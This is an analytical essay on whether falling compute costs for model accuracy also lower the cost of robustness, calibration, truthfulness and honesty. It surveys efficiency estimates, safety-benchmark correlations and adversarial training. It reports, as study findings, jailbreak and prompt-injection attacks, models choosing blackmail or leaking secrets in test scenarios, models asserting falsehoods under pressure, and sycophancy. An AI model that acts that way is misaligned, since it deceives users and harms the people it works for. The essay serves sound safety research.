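# Do efficiency gains for accuracy carry over to robustness, calibration and honesty?

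## Why the same accuracy costs less compute each year

Algorithmic progress in machine learning means developers can build a model of a given ability with less computation than before. Researchers have measured this trend in image classifiers and language models, and by most of their estimates the computation needed falls severalfold each year. They judge ability by headline accuracy, the share of ordinary test questions a model answers correctly, or by a score closely tied to it.

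Accuracy is only one of the properties that determine whether people can rely on a model. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its input to make it fail. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Truthfulness is whether a model's assertions are true. Honesty is whether those assertions match what the model itself takes to be true, so an honest model can still be wrong. The compute needed to reach a given level of these properties may or may not fall as fast as the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. Judging that requires knowing what the efficiency gains for accuracy consist of and how researchers measure them.

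### Compute, parameters and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and large models have many billions of them. Training runs the function on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability it gives that token. The loss is the average error in that comparison.

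Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard model, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI.

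Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula for that regularity. The version in widest use comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. If their sum, the reducible loss, falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.15, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, then halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

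Better chips, methods and data can all make a given loss cheaper to reach. Better chips lower the price of each operation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement at about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year. Better methods (a new architecture, a better optimizer) and data (cleaner or more instructive text) reduce the number of operations needed. Strictly, only these reductions count as efficiency gains, so a falling price is not enough to show one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) took the falling price of a fixed benchmark score among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining price fell by a factor of about 3 each year. This figure covers the cost of running models, not training them.

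Developers have used more compute even as their methods have become more efficient. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute.

### Estimating the rate

The most direct way to measure the yearly efficiency gain is to fix a performance level, find the least compute anyone had needed to reach it in each year, and fit a line to the logarithm of that compute over time. The slope of the line is the yearly gain. In an early result of this kind, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 open-source models and found in 2020 that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set the record in 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally, a halving about every 16 months. The measured gain depends on the performance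 level chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer methods look unimportant, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes the methods seem to explain all the progress.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) avoided choosing a single target by fitting one scaling law to models from many years. They gathered evaluations on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two old standard collections of English text, and had the necessary details for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In the scaling law, they replaced the model size N with an effective size, N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)), which grows with the calendar year Y even if N stays the same. They replaced the amount of data D with effective data in the same way. Since compute is proportional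 to N times D, the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

In the fitted equation, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7 times less compute each year, which later writers usually round to 3. The ten best-fitting versions of the equation gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of around 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues warned against relying on that number because their dataset contains no example of a gain as large as 10,000 times. They also could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better data.

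A more damaging objection is that the equation assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Some plainly have better ones, and those developers may also buy the most compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

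### Why small models gained less

The 2024 estimate assumes that progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor for every model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, such as the activation function, the optimizer or the way the model encodes word order, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of architecture, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding generous estimates from the literature for data, tokenizers and other innovations still left the total factor at small scale under 100, far below 22,000.

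Most of the missing gain seems to come from one change in architecture. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, which works through text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It was replaced by the Transformer, which relates each token directly to all the earlier ones. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at increasing sizes, the gap between them widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times to reach a lower one. The total gain since the LSTM, extrapolated to typical compute budgets of 2023, is 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Adding Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and data, brings the share from scale-dependent changes to 88%.

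A developer working at 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, may have seen efficiency improve only about 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that a decade of Moore's law would have given.

The rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline model. Suppose each model in a series of modern Transformers is trained with more compute than the last, and all use the same extra technique, which doubles efficiency at every scale. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to a plain Transformer.

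These results come from models of at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolating them to 2023 compute budgets means going roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The LSTM might also have done better with the years of tuning that Transformers have received. The direction of the finding is more certain than its size, because the gap already widens within the range tested, and the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the efficiency gain if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

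Better data is the other large source of savings. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. From the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair, the combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so here too the separate savings overlap. Patel and Han acknowledge that the yearly rate is low partly because their training runs were small. Several innovations in newer recipes exist to keep very large runs stable, and small runs benefit little from them.

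### A range from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, gives a range of current estimates in which the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low end is the 2024 result. The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and draws a line, for each capability level, through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold.

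*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate between these, with efficiency improving sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. It uses families of Llama models, whose members share a training recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the remaining improvement to better software. The result depends heavily on which family is used. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold improvement a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a 20-fold improvement.

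The newest pooled figure is lower, at about 2.5 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates to get this figure, giving half the weight to the running-cost result from *The Price of Progress*.

| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
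| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | none |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scale from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement, later training stages included | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
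| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

Estimates vary partly because data is scarce. Each estimate needs the models' release dates, capabilities and training compute, and developers often keep training compute secret. With few data points, one pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this implies a yearly gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

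The estimates also cover different things. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Analyses of recent models include some of the gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason at length. Early reasoning training alone improved efficiency by roughly a factor of 10 on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, inflates the estimates further if they leave out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Some developers also tune models toward popular benchmarks, so the measured gain may overstate the general one. Even estimates that agree may not be comparable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*,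 a forum post revised in 2026, notes that of three estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, two are for training a model and the third is for running one.

Compute and software have grown together, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that improvements credited to software may have been possible only because compute was rising. Efficiency gains of "several times a year" are a fair description of progress at the frontier, but a poor one of what a developer with a small, fixed budget has gained from better methods alone.

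### Capability per parameter

The Densing Law is the finding that the best capability per parameter among open-weight models doubles about every 3.5 months. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) first reported the trend, with a doubling time of 3.3 months based on 29 models. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 gives the 3.5-month figure, based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

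To measure density, Xiao and colleagues trained a set of small reference models and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the answers to test questions. They then fitted a second curve, with the help of larger, well-trained models, to convert that loss into a benchmark score. Running the two curves backwards gives a model's effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to match its score. Density is effective size divided by real size. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The law is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the highest densities over time.

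Density that doubles every 3.5 months grows nearly elevenfold a year. The law describes how small a model of given ability can be, so it bears mainly on the compute needed to run the model. Training compute does not fall elevenfold, because much of the rise in density came from training on more text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, so by the 6ND rule a Llama-3 model took over ten times as much compute to train as a Llama-1 model of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such rise in density for knowledge of rare facts.

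The law is based on scores from five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The other estimates hold constant either the loss on a body of text or a score built from benchmark results. None of the estimates tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of adversarial robustness, calibration, truthfulness or honesty, so the rate of improvement for those properties is unknown, whether the reported yearly gain is 3 times or 60 times.

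## What it means for a gain to carry over

An efficiency gain for accuracy carries over to another property if the compute needed for a fixed level of that property falls as fast. To put a number on this, let C(q, t) be the least training compute that reaches level q of a property with the methods and data of year t. The yearly reduction factor is

g = C(q, t) / C(q, t + 1)

so g = 3 means that the same level costs a third as much compute a year later. The carry-over ratio compares the factor for the property with the factor for accuracy:

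carry-over ratio = ln g(property) / ln g(accuracy)

The ratio uses logarithms because gains compound from year to year. A ratio of 1 means that the gain carries over in full. A ratio of 0 means that achieving the property takes as much compute as before, and a negative ratio means that it takes more. The ratio is a new measure, and researchers in the field do not report it.

### A worked example

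Suppose a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model with a certain accuracy and a certain adversarial robustness, and no smaller run could have reached either. As methods improve, the compute needed for that accuracy halves every 8 months, while the compute needed for that robustness halves every 24 months.

After three years, reaching the old accuracy takes 1/22.6 as much compute, or about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching the old robustness takes 1/2.8 as much, or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer who uses only enough compute to reach the old accuracy therefore uses an eighth of what the old robustness requires. The yearly factors are 2.83 for accuracy and 1.41 for robustness, and the carry-over ratio is 1/3.

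In general, the shortfall after T years is g(accuracy)^((1 − r)T), where r is the carry-over ratio. For any r below 1, the shortfall grows faster when the compute needed for accuracy falls faster. Current estimates of that fall range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. With r = 1/3, the shortfall after three years is 9-fold at the low end of that range and 3,600-fold at the high end.

C(q, t) has to include any compute spent on safety training, and it should count only models that also reach the accuracy in question. Otherwise the minimum could come from a useless model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. It takes almost no compute to build a model that never helps with weapons if the model doesn't have to be able to do anything else.

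### Three ways a property can depend on training

A property may follow from capability. For example, any model that knows more and reasons better may repeat fewer popular misconceptions, however its developer achieved the improvement. In that case, anything that reduces the compute needed for a given accuracy also reduces the compute needed for the property by the same factor, so the ratio is 1. A new model should then do as well on the property as an old model of equal accuracy that needed more compute.

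Other properties may depend on sheer size, meaning the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Knowledge of rare facts seems to be one, since the earlier work on incompressible knowledge found no increase in the amount stored per parameter. Better methods let a developer reach the old accuracy with a smaller model, but they don't preserve the property, so the ratio is 0 and the smaller the model is, the worse it should do on that property. It matters whether parameters or data are responsible, because many recent small models were trained on more text than the large models they replaced.

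A property may also depend on separate work, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions. A cheap model's accuracy is then a poor guide to that property, which could be better or worse than in its expensive predecessor depending on what work the developer did. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents, concludes that fine-tuning aimed at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability scaling would predict.

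Models use some of this compute after training. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) varied how long open-weight reasoning models could think before answering. One of them, QwQ-32B, went from about 35% to about 75% robustness to planted instructions as its thinking limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer thinking did little to help models refuse harmful requests, so compute that improves one kind of robustness may not improve another.

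When safety training uses separate compute, the carry-over ratio can be high while models trained with little compute remain unprotected. Suppose the model in the worked example also needs 10^22 FLOP of safety training, and that this amount never falls. Safety training makes up 1% of the total compute at first and 18% after three years. The total for an accurate and safe model still falls 18.6-fold, compared with 22.6-fold for accuracy alone, so the carry-over ratio is 0.94. But a developer who skips the safety training gets the same accuracy without the protection.

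Most properties probably combine these forms. Researchers can tell the forms apart by comparing models of equal accuracy that differ in size, date or developer.

### The Safetywashing study

The closest thing to a first test is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether benchmarks labeled "safety" measure anything other than general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The study measured how closely each property follows capability and training compute, but it did not measure rates over time.

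Ren and colleagues tested 26 open-weight chat models, from Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Falcon with 180 billion, and 27 base models. They first gave each model a capability score:

1. They collected the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They found the first principal component of the results, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It captured 71% of the variance among chat models and 78% among base models.
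3. They used each model's position along that component as its score. Among the chat models the scores ran from −7.56 to 4.85.

They then computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with benchmark scores flipped where necessary so that higher means safer. This correlation compares two rankings of the same models. It is 100% if the order is identical, −100% if it is reversed and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate.

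Ren and colleagues found that ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treat anything below 40% as low. Epoch AI later found a median correlation of 73% across 17 benchmarks. A safety test that correlates with capability at 70% or 80% therefore behaves like another capability test.

| Property | Test | Capability, chat models | Compute, chat models | Capability, base models |
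|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Robustness to older text attacks | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% | – |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% | – |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% | −79.2% |
| | TAP (prompts written by another model) | −42.8% | −22.5% | −78.7% |
| | GCG (optimized strings of tokens) | −28.4% | −9.2% | −61.5% |
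| Calibration* | RMS calibration error | 20.1% | – | 2.5% |
| | Brier score | 95.5% | – | 98.6% |
| Not echoing the user's views | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 82.2% | 81.6% | 70.3% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −49.9% | −31.6% | −48.3% |
| Pleasing human judges | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% | – |
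| Tests for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| Lack of bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% | 30.8% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% | −31.6% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% | 14.1% |
| Lack of weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |

*For calibration, the correlation is with accuracy on the same questions (the MMLU benchmark) instead of the capability score.

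Scores on about half the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These benchmarks include TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and the older adversarial tests, whose questions researchers selected or altered to make the models of the time fail. AdvGLUE, for example, adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to an ordinary language test called GLUE. GLUE itself correlates with capability at 61.7%, so the attacks did not separate robustness from general ability.

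By contrast, more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. The link between capability and vulnerability is much stronger among base models, probably because they haven't been trained to refuse, so a more capable one is better at carrying out harmful requests. Refusal training seems to weaken the link, as one would expect if resistance depends on separate effort. Image classifiers show the same split, with accuracy on naturally difficult photographs correlating with ordinary accuracy at 97.9%, while robustness to images optimized by an attacker correlates at −41.8%.

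Whether a gain in accuracy carries over to calibration depends on the measure. RMS calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, and it is nearly unrelated to accuracy. The Brier score tracks accuracy almost perfectly because it also rewards correct answers.

The high correlations don't establish whether truthfulness depends on capability or on size. The models all came out in 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones generally had more training compute. Among base models, the rankings by capability and by compute correlate at 96.5%. A property that needs a large model would have a carry-over ratio of 0, and one that needs only a capable model would have a ratio of 1, but the two would look the same in this table.

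### Results since 2024

Later studies have mostly confirmed that robustness is only loosely correlated with capability, though the sign of the correlation varies between studies. The closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), measured capability with two knowledge tests and jailbreak resistance with 50 forbidden requests, each in three published jailbreak templates. The correlation was 8% across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 34% across a larger set of 41. The paper also tested models in fictional scenarios with an incentive to blackmail someone or leak secrets. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44% in the smaller set and −16% in the larger one. Neither difference between the two sets exceeds the margin of error.

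Wang and colleagues found that safety scores varied widely among models of similar capability. Among the more capable models, the jailbreak safety score ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, and the score for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for over half of the remaining differences in rank on jailbreaks and about a third on blackmail and leaks. Each developer contributed only a few models, and the two knowledge tests used to measure capability may miss some kinds of it. Still, the pattern is much easier to explain if developers spend different amounts on robustness than if robustness comes with capability.

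Tests of AI agents give similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 frontier models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports little or no consistent relationship between the two, and notes that GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o despite being about ten times larger. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, scores were only weakly related to the models' popularity ratings.

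Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training practice. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of human-rights scenarios, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

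There are exceptions in both directions. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models were generally safer when operating a computer over many steps, especially among proprietary models, which may also have had more safety tuning. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own.

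*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty by comparing what a model believes with what it asserts under pressure. Across 27 models, more training compute went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 87.3%) but lower honesty (−59.9%).

The result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has reversed. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open-weight models roughly 42,000 factual questions and added a user's wrong opinion to see which correct answers the models would abandon. More accurate models abandoned fewer of them, with a Pearson correlation of −73% between accuracy and sycophancy. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the Safetywashing team, had called such a reversal a reasonable prediction, because TruthfulQA scores had also correlated less with scale among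 weaker models.

The reversal may be due as much to differences between the tests as to differences between the models. The earlier sycophancy test used questions of opinion, whereas every question in the 2026 study has a checkable answer, and a model that can answer a question reliably should be less likely to defer to the user. Seo and colleagues found that models deferred most on the hardest questions. Larger models were also no better at correcting their own wrong answers when the user's opinion was wrong too.

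### Why a correlation is not a rate

A correlation across models describes how they rank against each other, while the carry-over ratio describes how the compute needed to reach a given score changes over time. In the worked example, suppose ten developers train models in the same year with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Models from larger runs are both more accurate and more robust, so the correlation is 100%, but the carry-over ratio is still only 1/3.

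The correlation can also be close to 0 while the carry-over ratio is high, such as the 0.94 in the earlier calculation. This can happen if safety training takes few resources but only some developers do it, and those developers are spread evenly over all levels of capability.

Mixing models from several years also makes it hard to separate the effect of capability from that of release date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the two correlate at 88% across 757 models. One reader of the Safetywashing team's post objected that more capable models also came out later, when developers had more safety techniques, so a positive correlation might reflect only release date. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from new models, the strongly negative correlations for that property could turn positive. A member of the team agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not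 persist, and suggested calculating them within one class or family of models.

Small samples can also produce a pattern by chance. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −64% between two agent-safety benchmarks in seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

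Measuring the ratio directly would require running the same test on models from many years whose training compute is known. Even then, the choice of test could distort the result. If nearly every model scores close to the maximum, a new model trained with little compute looks as robust as an old one trained with much more, and the gain appears to carry over fully. When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single well-known jailbreak, half refused every request. Scores averaged over three jailbreaks no longer clustered at the maximum and showed large differences between models.

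Tests that partly measure accuracy, such as TruthfulQA and the Brier score, also push the ratio towards 1, since their scores improve with any gain in capability. Some agent tests have the reverse problem, because they count a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on one of them, AgentHarm, but was one of the weakest on science questions. It may have lacked the ability to finish the harmful tasks.

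The level q has to specify an attack, because attacks also improve and models can come to resist an old attack without resisting new ones, as the contrast between the older text tests and the jailbreaks suggests. Suppose that each year better methods cut the compute needed to resist a fixed attack by a factor of 1.41, as in the worked example, while better attacks double the compute needed to resist the strongest one available. The carry-over ratio for the fixed attack is still 1/3, but the compute needed to resist the strongest current attack rises by a factor of 1.41 a year, which gives a ratio of −1/3.

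## Adversarial robustness in image classifiers

Image classification comes closest to having a record of how much compute a fixed level of robustness takes. Researchers have run much the same attack on the same small dataset, CIFAR-10, since 2017, so scores from different years are roughly comparable. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one of ten things, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. Models train on 50,000 images and are tested on the other 10,000. The best ordinary classifiers get almost all the test images right. Researchers in this field call headline accuracy "clean accuracy" because nobody has tampered with the images.

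### The attack and the defense

In the standard attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change every pixel of a test image by up to a small limit, ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, and a person can normally still see what the image shows. The attack succeeds if the model assigns the changed image to any wrong class. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within that limit.

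Finding the worst possible δ is impractical for a large network, so attackers search for one that works well enough. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's loss, then changes each pixel's value by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and trims any change that exceeds the limit. AutoAttack, now the standard, combines four different attacks.

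An ordinary classifier has almost no resistance. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained one to 95% clean accuracy, and a 20-step PGD attack reduced it to 0%. The main defense is adversarial training, which developers also apply to language models. It attacks the training images as training goes on and teaches the model to classify the attacked versions. Formally, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

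min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

where f_θ is the model and L is its loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Madry and colleagues introduced the multi-step version in 2017 and reached 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. By 2023 the record was 71%.

The inner maximum is what makes this expensive, since the developer has to run an attack on every batch of images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the cost in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on a batch. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much as a forward pass. An ordinary training step therefore costs 3 forward passes. A step with the usual 10-step attack costs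 27:

1. One forward pass on the clean images gives the attack a reference point (1).
2. Each of the ten attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass. This backward pass costs only as much as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the pixels and not for the parameters (20).
3. The training loss compares the model's outputs on the clean and the attacked images, which takes two more forward passes (2).
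4. The final backward pass covers both sets of images, so it costs twice the usual amount (4).

Each step of robust training therefore takes about 9 times as much compute as a step of ordinary training. If that multiple stays constant, it does not lower the carry-over ratio, because better methods reduce the compute for both kinds of training by the same factor.

### How robust accuracy grows with compute

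The most pessimistic evidence comes from Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying the size of the network (36 million to 266 million parameters), the number of attack steps (1 to 10), the loss function, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic images. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the most robust model in each bin and fitted a power law:

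robust accuracy = k × FLOP^0.01

The fit has an R² of 0.76, so it explains about three quarters of the variation among these best models. With an exponent this small, a 1% relative gain, such as from 60% to 60.6%, takes about 2.7 times the compute (1.01^100), and a 10% relative gain, such as from 60% to 66%, takes about 14,000 times the compute (1.1^100).

The second figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast. The training runs covered a hundredfold range of compute, over which the fitted curve rises by less than 5% in relative terms, or about three percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues also give the exponent to only one significant digit. Any value from 0.005 to 0.015 rounds to 0.01, and within that range the increase in compute needed for a 10% gain varies from about 600-fold to about 190-million-fold.

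Their most robust model also reached only 60.14%, well short of the record of 71%. One recipe had scored 63.58% in its original publication but only 59.92% when Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt it, and they could not find the cause. They suspect such recipes are sensitive to small changes in the set-up. If the power law held, going from 60.14% to 71% would take about 16 million times the compute. Nobody used anywhere near that much, so nearly all of the difference must have come from better data and methods. This is the distortion Epoch AI described for hard targets.

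The exponent also varies. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest network took 2.4 times as long to train as the smallest and reached 36.0% robust accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the smallest. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.14. Robust accuracy was much lower on ImageNet, which left more room for improvement.

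Bartoldson and colleagues made more progress by focusing more on data. They trained more than 200 models, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. They fitted the results with the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models, replacing tokens with training images and letting the constants E and B depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Their loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. The fitted exponents are 0.24 for parameters and 0.23 for images, so halving the reducible loss takes about 370 times the compute, compared with about 90 times for language models. More compute therefore reduces the loss in robust training too, but more slowly than in language models.

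The formula also showed that the 2023 record holder was too large for its amount of training data. With a better balance of model size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness using 20% less training compute and 70% less inference compute. When they used the record holder's full training compute on a network less than a third of its size, robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

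That model took over 10^21 FLOP to train. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reached 94% clean accuracy with 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP. The highly robust model used nearly three million times the compute for almost the same clean accuracy.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data. Their published coefficients imply that, with perfect data, going from 75% to 80% takes roughly 30 times the compute, while going from 80% to 85% takes several hundred times. They estimate that matching human performance, which is also around 90%, would take about 10^30 FLOP. That is up to 10,000 times the largest AI training runs so far, and almost nine orders of magnitude more than the largest run in their own study. The estimate is far outside the range of their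 data, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and it assumes that methods stop improving.

To understand the ceiling, the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked images. From their answers, the team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the altered picture no longer fit its original label. Some had become too ambiguous to identify. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or object, and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model.

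If people would also have recognized the 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the fitted curve. Dropping the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human benchmark is weak evidence because it relies on three raters from a single research group. Still, the finding explains why a formula fitted only to models would level off below 100%, and it limits which levels of robustness are worth tracking. A model that sees images as people do will be marked wrong wherever the "correct" label is wrong, however much compute it uses.

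### The fall in cost at 45%

A scaling law describes how performance changes with compute for one set of methods. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach about 45% robust accuracy, roughly what Madry and colleagues had achieved.

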